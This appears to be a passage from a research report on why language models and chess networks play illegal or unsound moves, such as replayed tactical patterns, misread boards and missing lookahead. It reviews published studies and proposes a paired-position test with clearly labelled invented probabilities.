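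The averages are a poor way to rank the models because a few extreme scores can dominate them. In one position, White could take Black's queen with a pawn, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it at +8,500. After the colours were swapped, it answered −30,000. A negative score is correct from White's side, because Black can now take White's queen, but the study presents the change as a collapse from victory to defeat. Gemini apparently recognised who was winning both times but gave absurdly large numbers.

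The December version also counts some failures to notice a change as stability. It included pairs of positions that are one move apart and look nearly the same in FEN, but only pairs that Stockfish scored very differently. These pairs are useful for studying replayed patterns, because a model that relies on appearance would score both positions alike. But the study treated similar scores as a good result, and GPT-5.1 ranked first with an average gap of 298 centipawns.

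### Missed wins

The same study counts "tactical blindness", which seems closer to the question of unsound moves. In positions where Stockfish found a forced mate or another decisive result, the researchers checked whether the model's score reflected it. GPT-5.1 made 495 such errors, Grok 441 and Gemini 133. One of the study's two definitions counts any score below 10,000 centipawns as an error, so Gemini's tendency to give enormous scores may have lowered its error count.

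The error they illustrate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a position where White's queen is giving check:

`2Q3k1/5p1p/6p1/3P4/P7/6q1/1r6/5R1K b - - 5 36`

Claude scored the position as a draw, presumably because a queen can often check an exposed king forever. Stockfish found that Black wins by force. After `Kg7`, White loses the queen if it gives another check, and Black threatens mate on both g2 and h2. Claude seems to have applied a familiar idea without examining the replies. This resembles replaying a pattern, although Claude gave a score rather than a move.

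Claude could not have chosen a wrong legal move here, because `Kg7` is Black's only legal move. A later revision of the study no longer presents GPT-5.1 as the least stable model under rotation, and it notes that every position in its forced-move set has a single legal move. The counts of tactical blindness therefore measure how badly models judge positions rather than how often they miss a winning move.

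## How to tell a replayed pattern from other errors

When a model plays a familiar move that doesn't work, the move alone rarely shows what went wrong. In the back-rank position from the start of this report, White mates with `Re8#`. A black knight on e4 would make the move illegal by blocking the rook, and a black rook on d8 would make it a blunder. A model could write `Re8` in either position for several different reasons.

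### What each cause predicts

| Cause | `Re8` when a knight blocks the file | `Re8+` when a rook guards e8 | What should make the error rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong board | Likely if the model has lost track of the knight | Likely if the model has lost track of the rook | Correcting the model's internal board |
| Replayed pattern | Likely | Likely | Removing the cue, which here is the shut-in king |
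| No lookahead | Unlikely | Possible, and likelier still if the refutation takes several moves | Time to calculate |
| Imitation of weak players | Unlikely | Likely | Signs that the players are strong |
| Formatting fault | Possible | Possible | A different prompt or notation |

Any of the five causes could produce the losing move, so a single blunder is weak evidence for any one of them. The illegal move is stronger evidence because valid game records contain no illegal moves for a model to imitate, and a player doesn't need to look ahead to see that a knight is in the way.

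It is still hard to tell whether a model has the board wrong or is replaying a pattern. Balogh and Jelasity treated a move from an empty square as a clear sign that the model has the board wrong. But a model that wrote `h5f7` after its queen had left h5 might also be replaying the string that usually gives scholar's mate.

Formatting faults are easier to identify, because they shouldn't depend much on the position. *ChessArena* counted illegal moves separately from answers its software couldn't read. With 24 or more pieces on the board, 7.4% of answers were unreadable and 5.5% were illegal. With 12 or fewer, 6.1% were still unreadable but only 1.6% were illegal. Many studies combine the two. *Generalization or Memorization?*, for example, counts both as failures in its legality figures.

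### Sorting illegal moves by the rule they break

Toshniwal and colleagues made an early attempt to diagnose illegal moves in 2021. They gave a model the starting square of a piece, as described earlier, and sorted its illegal destinations into four classes:

- An unreachable square is one that no type of piece could reach from the starting square.
- A syntax error is a move that the piece on that square could never make, such as a bishop moving along a file.
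- A path obstruction is a move through or onto a piece that is in the way.
- A pseudo-legal move leaves the player's own king in check.

Unreachable squares were very rare. These are the other errors per 1,000 prompts, for models trained on three numbers of games:

| Error | Piece in the prompt | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The one the player moved | 168 | 16 | 1 |
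| Syntax | Another movable piece | 173 | 15 | 4 |
| Path obstruction | The one the player moved | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| Path obstruction | Another movable piece | 90 | 54 | 26 |
| Pseudo-legal | The one the player moved | 40 | 25 | 12 |
| Pseudo-legal | Another movable piece | 80 | 72 | 49 |

Syntax errors nearly disappeared with more data, while other errors fell much more slowly. A syntax error is fairly good evidence that the model's representation of the board is wrong, because the model has moved a piece as if it were a different type. A path obstruction is ambiguous, because `Re8` through the knight would count as one whether that representation misplaced the knight or placed it correctly but didn't affect the move.

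Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the models may have "mimicked" moves with clear paths and safe kings from their training data without learning a general rule. Their results for rooks fit this idea. The model trained on 200,000 games sent a rook through another piece in 3 of 355 prompts when the player had moved that rook, but in 17 of 267 when the player had moved something else. But the difference could again be due to fewer training examples of the second kind.

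The researchers also trained models on games in which some moves included the letter of the piece, so they could prompt such a model with `N` and see which square it gave for a knight. After training on 200,000 games, the model named the square of a movable piece of the right type 100% of the time for the type the player moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. Yet the same model made 19 path obstructions (moves through an occupied square) per 1,000 prompts with the piece the player moved, and 29 with other pieces. The test didn't cover the opponent's pieces, so the model may have failed to track the ones in the way.

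The model also made errors when the king was in check and the prompt named another piece to move. It left the king in check in 7 of 26 answers when the player had actually moved that piece, and in 16 of 33 when the player had not. When the king wasn't in check, the researchers counted no answers that exposed it by moving another piece. This doesn't show that the model could recognise pins, because the prompts named only pieces with a legal move, and a pinned piece often has none.

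Davis and Sukthankar (2024) later found that the same model could regularly play 30 moves before an illegal one. This fits its 97.7% rate of legal answers, which would give it about a 50% chance of getting through 30 moves if errors were independent.

### A paired test

A better way to detect replayed patterns is to compare positions that differ in a single respect. These three all have White to move:

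| Position | FEN | `Re8` is |
|---|---|---|
| Motif works | `6k1/5ppp/8/8/3n4/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 30` | mate |
| File blocked | `6k1/5ppp/8/8/4n3/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 30` | illegal |
| Control | `6k1/5pp1/7p/8/4n3/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 30` | illegal |

Placing the knight on e4 instead of d4 blocks the file but leaves the cue for a back-rank mate, a king shut in behind its own pawns. In the control, the knight still blocks the file, but Black's h-pawn has moved up a square. This removes the cue, because the king could escape to h7.

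The replay score is

R = ln p(`Re8` | file blocked) − ln p(`Re8` | control).

If R is above zero, the cue makes the model more likely to play a move that can't work, as we would expect if it had partially memorised the tactic. A researcher using SAN should measure the probability of the three characters `Re8`, so that the result also includes `Re8+` and `Re8#`.

The probabilities below are invented:

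| Invented model | Motif works | File blocked | Control | Replay score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 6% | 0.2% | 3.4 |
| B | 85% | 6% | 5% | 0.2 |
| C | 85% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 3.4 |

Models A and B play the same illegal move equally often when the file is blocked. The cue makes A 30 times as likely to play it, but B plays it nearly as often without the cue. B's errors probably come from losing track of the knight or from handling blocked lines badly in general. Model C has the same score as A, but it would play the illegal move only about three times in 10,000. A study should therefore report the probabilities along with the score.

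The score can also change because other moves have become more or less attractive. White can win the knight with `Rxe4` in both blocked positions, which helps keep the alternatives similar. Researchers could correct for any remaining difference by measuring the score of `Re8` relative to that of a move such as `h3` in each position.

For unsound moves, the move should be as bad in the control as in the original position. The back-rank position works well because, with a black rook on d8, `Re8+` loses a rook whether Black's pawn is on h7 or h6. A good control for the capture on f7 is harder to find. When Black's queen guards the pawn, the capture loses about two pawns' worth of material, but without the bishop's support it loses the queen. A model might avoid the capture in that control simply because it is a much worse move.

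A real test would need many motifs and many positions. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess transformer that simulates players of different strengths. It uses 172 yes-or-no labels that a program can compute from the board, including a set that records whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. Researchers could use such labels to find naturally occurring pairs of positions that match on nearly everything except one condition.

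The test is harder to run on models that read only move lists, because each position needs a game leading up to it. Those games should be equally ordinary, since Carlini's model solved far fewer puzzles after bizarre moves. If a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, researchers can only estimate them by sampling answers. In 1,000 samples from each position, model A would play `Re8` about 60 times with the file blocked and twice in the control. The control count could easily range from zero to five, so the score would be very imprecise.

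### A wrong board or an ignored one

An error in the model's internal board could also produce a high replay score, if the cue causes that error. In the training games, back-rank mates by a rook on e8 usually came with an open e-file, so a shut-in king might lead a model to represent the file as open. A board probe can check for this. If the probe shows e4 as empty, the researcher can edit the model's activations to add a knight there and see whether `Re8` becomes less likely. If it does, the model probably made the error because its internal board was wrong.

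If the probe finds the knight, the researcher can remove it instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives 50% to `Rxe4`, 30% to `Re8` and 10% to `h3`. Removing the knight should eliminate the capture, and the other moves will then share its 50%. Even if the edit does nothing else, `Re8` will rise to 60% and `h3` to 20%, so `Re8` will still be three times as likely as `h3`. If the ratio stays at three, the knight was affecting the probability of the capture but not that of the mate. If the ratio rises well above three, the knight was affecting both, but the mating cue partly outweighed its effect on the mate. Either result would fit partial memorisation.

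The probe has to work on the altered positions as well as on ordinary ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that probes for strategic concepts trained on standard chess were 10–20% less accurate on Chess960. The paper concludes that the chess model relies on memorised patterns. But the model might still represent the concepts in the new positions, in a slightly different way that the probes fail to detect.

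Researchers can ask a closed model questions about the board instead of probing it. *ChessQA* includes questions about which pieces are on the board, whether a king is in check, which squares a piece controls, and what the position is after up to 15 given moves. It would be best to ask these in a separate conversation from the request for a move, because describing the board could change the move the model gives. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked language models whether openings were legal if the bishops and knights had swapped places. As a similar check, it also asked where those pieces started, with 15 answers for each, to make sure that a wrong verdict didn't come from misunderstanding the setup.

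### Weak players and missing lookahead

A legal blunder could also get a high replay score because the model is imitating weak players, since people fall for tempting mates too. Researchers can test for this by keeping the position and changing only the information about the players' strength. Maia-3, which Litman studied, takes a rating as an input, so this doesn't require changing the model. For a model that reads PGN, researchers can change the ratings in the header. Carlini presented his games as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. He thought this made little difference but didn't run a comparison. With access to the activations, researchers could also use Karvonen's skill vector.

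Knowing whose games the model learned from also helps. According to a 2023 OpenAI paper quoted in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024), the PGN games in GPT-4's initial training were all between players rated at least 1800. Players at that level still blunder, but rarely in the simplest ways. If GPT-4 moved a rook onto a guarded square more often than 1800-rated players do in similar positions, imitating those games couldn't explain the difference.

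A lack of lookahead should cause more errors as the refutation gets longer. A rook guarding e8 is visible on the current board, so a model that had learned all the motif's conditions could reject `Re8+` without calculating. Researchers could also add the bad move to the game and check the model's next prediction. If the model gives `Rxe8` a high probability, it can find the refutation after the blunder is played, even though it didn't avoid the blunder.

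Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles where their Leela network found the right move in its middle layers but dropped it by the final output. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A probe could also decode the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. A network can therefore do some of the calculation and still choose the wrong move, so a blunder doesn't show that lookahead was missing.

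### Experiments that change a cue

Nobody appears to have published a paired test of this kind for tactical motifs. In one of the closest experiments, Kutasov and Steinberg changed the text that Chess-GPT read without changing the position. They took games in which the player to move was in check and deleted the "+" from the previous move, so that `Nd4+` became `Nd4`. The model's chance of writing a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%, and thirty sparse autoencoder features that normally respond to check almost never became active. The experiment was part of a five-day project that they warn may contain bugs.

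Yusuf, in *Checking out models*, reports a similar fall, from 99.3% to 57.6%. Removing the "x" from captures reduced legal moves less, from 99.1% to 89.6%. Yusuf concludes that the model relied on the "+" and didn't work out checks from the positions of the pieces.

In the training games, a move written without a "+" never gave check, so `Nd4` implies a position in which the knight doesn't attack the king. If the knight would give check in the position the model has tracked, a model that had learned the notation perfectly might infer that it had misplaced a piece. Similarly, a capture written without its "x" implies that the destination square was empty.

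Chess-GPT could apparently detect checks on its own. When Kutasov and Steinberg stopped the text just before a "+", which marks check, the model predicted it about 97% of the time. After further training on 10,000 games without "+", Yusuf's version made legal moves 92.2% of the time when "+" was missing. He thinks the training forced the model to develop a new way of detecting check. The training may instead have taught the model that a move without "+" could still give check, which would explain why so few games were enough.

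Yusuf also tested the model on 1,000 moves that gave checkmate. It wrote "#" after 79.6% of them, and nearly all its errors were writing "+", for check, instead. This suggests that it detected the attack on the king more reliably than the lack of an escape, a bit like learning the cue for a tactic better than the conditions that make it work. The test included only real mates, so it doesn't show how often the model would write "#" when the king could escape.

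Parfenova changed the positions in 25 puzzles by moving a king or pawn. The model changed its move in 96% of the variants, so it wasn't simply repeating its answers. But she didn't choose changes that would spoil a particular tactic, and the new move could still be a replayed one.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined the explanations a model gave when it wrongly declared checkmate. In one position, Black's king is on g8 and White has a rook on e7 and bishops on e6 and g7. The model wrote that the rook gave check and that Black had no defence. In fact, the bishop on e6 gives the check, and Black can block it by moving a knight from e5 to f7. The position would be checkmate without that move, which is Black's only legal one.

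On another board, the model used almost the same sentence with a different piece and square. Its false claims of checkmate had an average similarity of 0.68, while explanations of different moves on different boards averaged 0.27. The paper takes this as evidence that features of the position trigger a memorised script. However, any two claims of checkmate will have a lot in common. Comparing the false claims with true ones would show more clearly whether the wording was related to the error.

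### The effect of the prompt

A model's play can depend heavily on the text around a position. In 2023, Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct a PGN header and the whole game so far before every move. This is a completion model, which continues a text, while a chat model answers messages. Most chat models played badly in 2024, but Willison describes experiments in which the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older completion model. The two prompt changes that helped most were including three examples, each with a game and a correct answer, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before writing its own.

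Repeating the game adds no information about the position, so the model had been failing to use information it already had. The repetition may have helped it work out where the pieces were, which would suggest that its earlier errors came from tracking the board incorrectly. It also made the text look more like an ordinary game record, and the familiar format may have helped the model retrieve good moves. The summary doesn't divide the errors by type, so we can't tell whether fewer of them were replayed tactics.

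*ChessArena*'s 2025 results with GPT-4.1 suggest that the format of the move history matters too. When the model had no list of legal moves, adding the history in PGN raised its share of legal moves by 7 percentage points, but adding the same history in UCI raised it by less than 2. PGN names the pieces and is probably more familiar to the model.

The newest models depend less on these tricks for legal play. In November 2024, Willison wrote that no model from any company but OpenAI had shown a talent for chess. Two chat models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, rarely made an illegal move on the 2026 leaderboard described earlier. But they also received the position, so their results don't show how well they would do with the bare prompts of 2024.

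*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives models the FEN and the legal moves but no history, so the preceding moves offer no cue. It cautions that better puzzle-solving doesn't by itself establish better play from ordinary openings. It measures quality only for moves that its program accepts, and an illegal or unreadable answer ends the game. A paired test should use the same prompt for all three positions and then repeat the comparison in another format. A replay score that appeared in only one format would suggest that the model was responding to the text as much as to the tactic.
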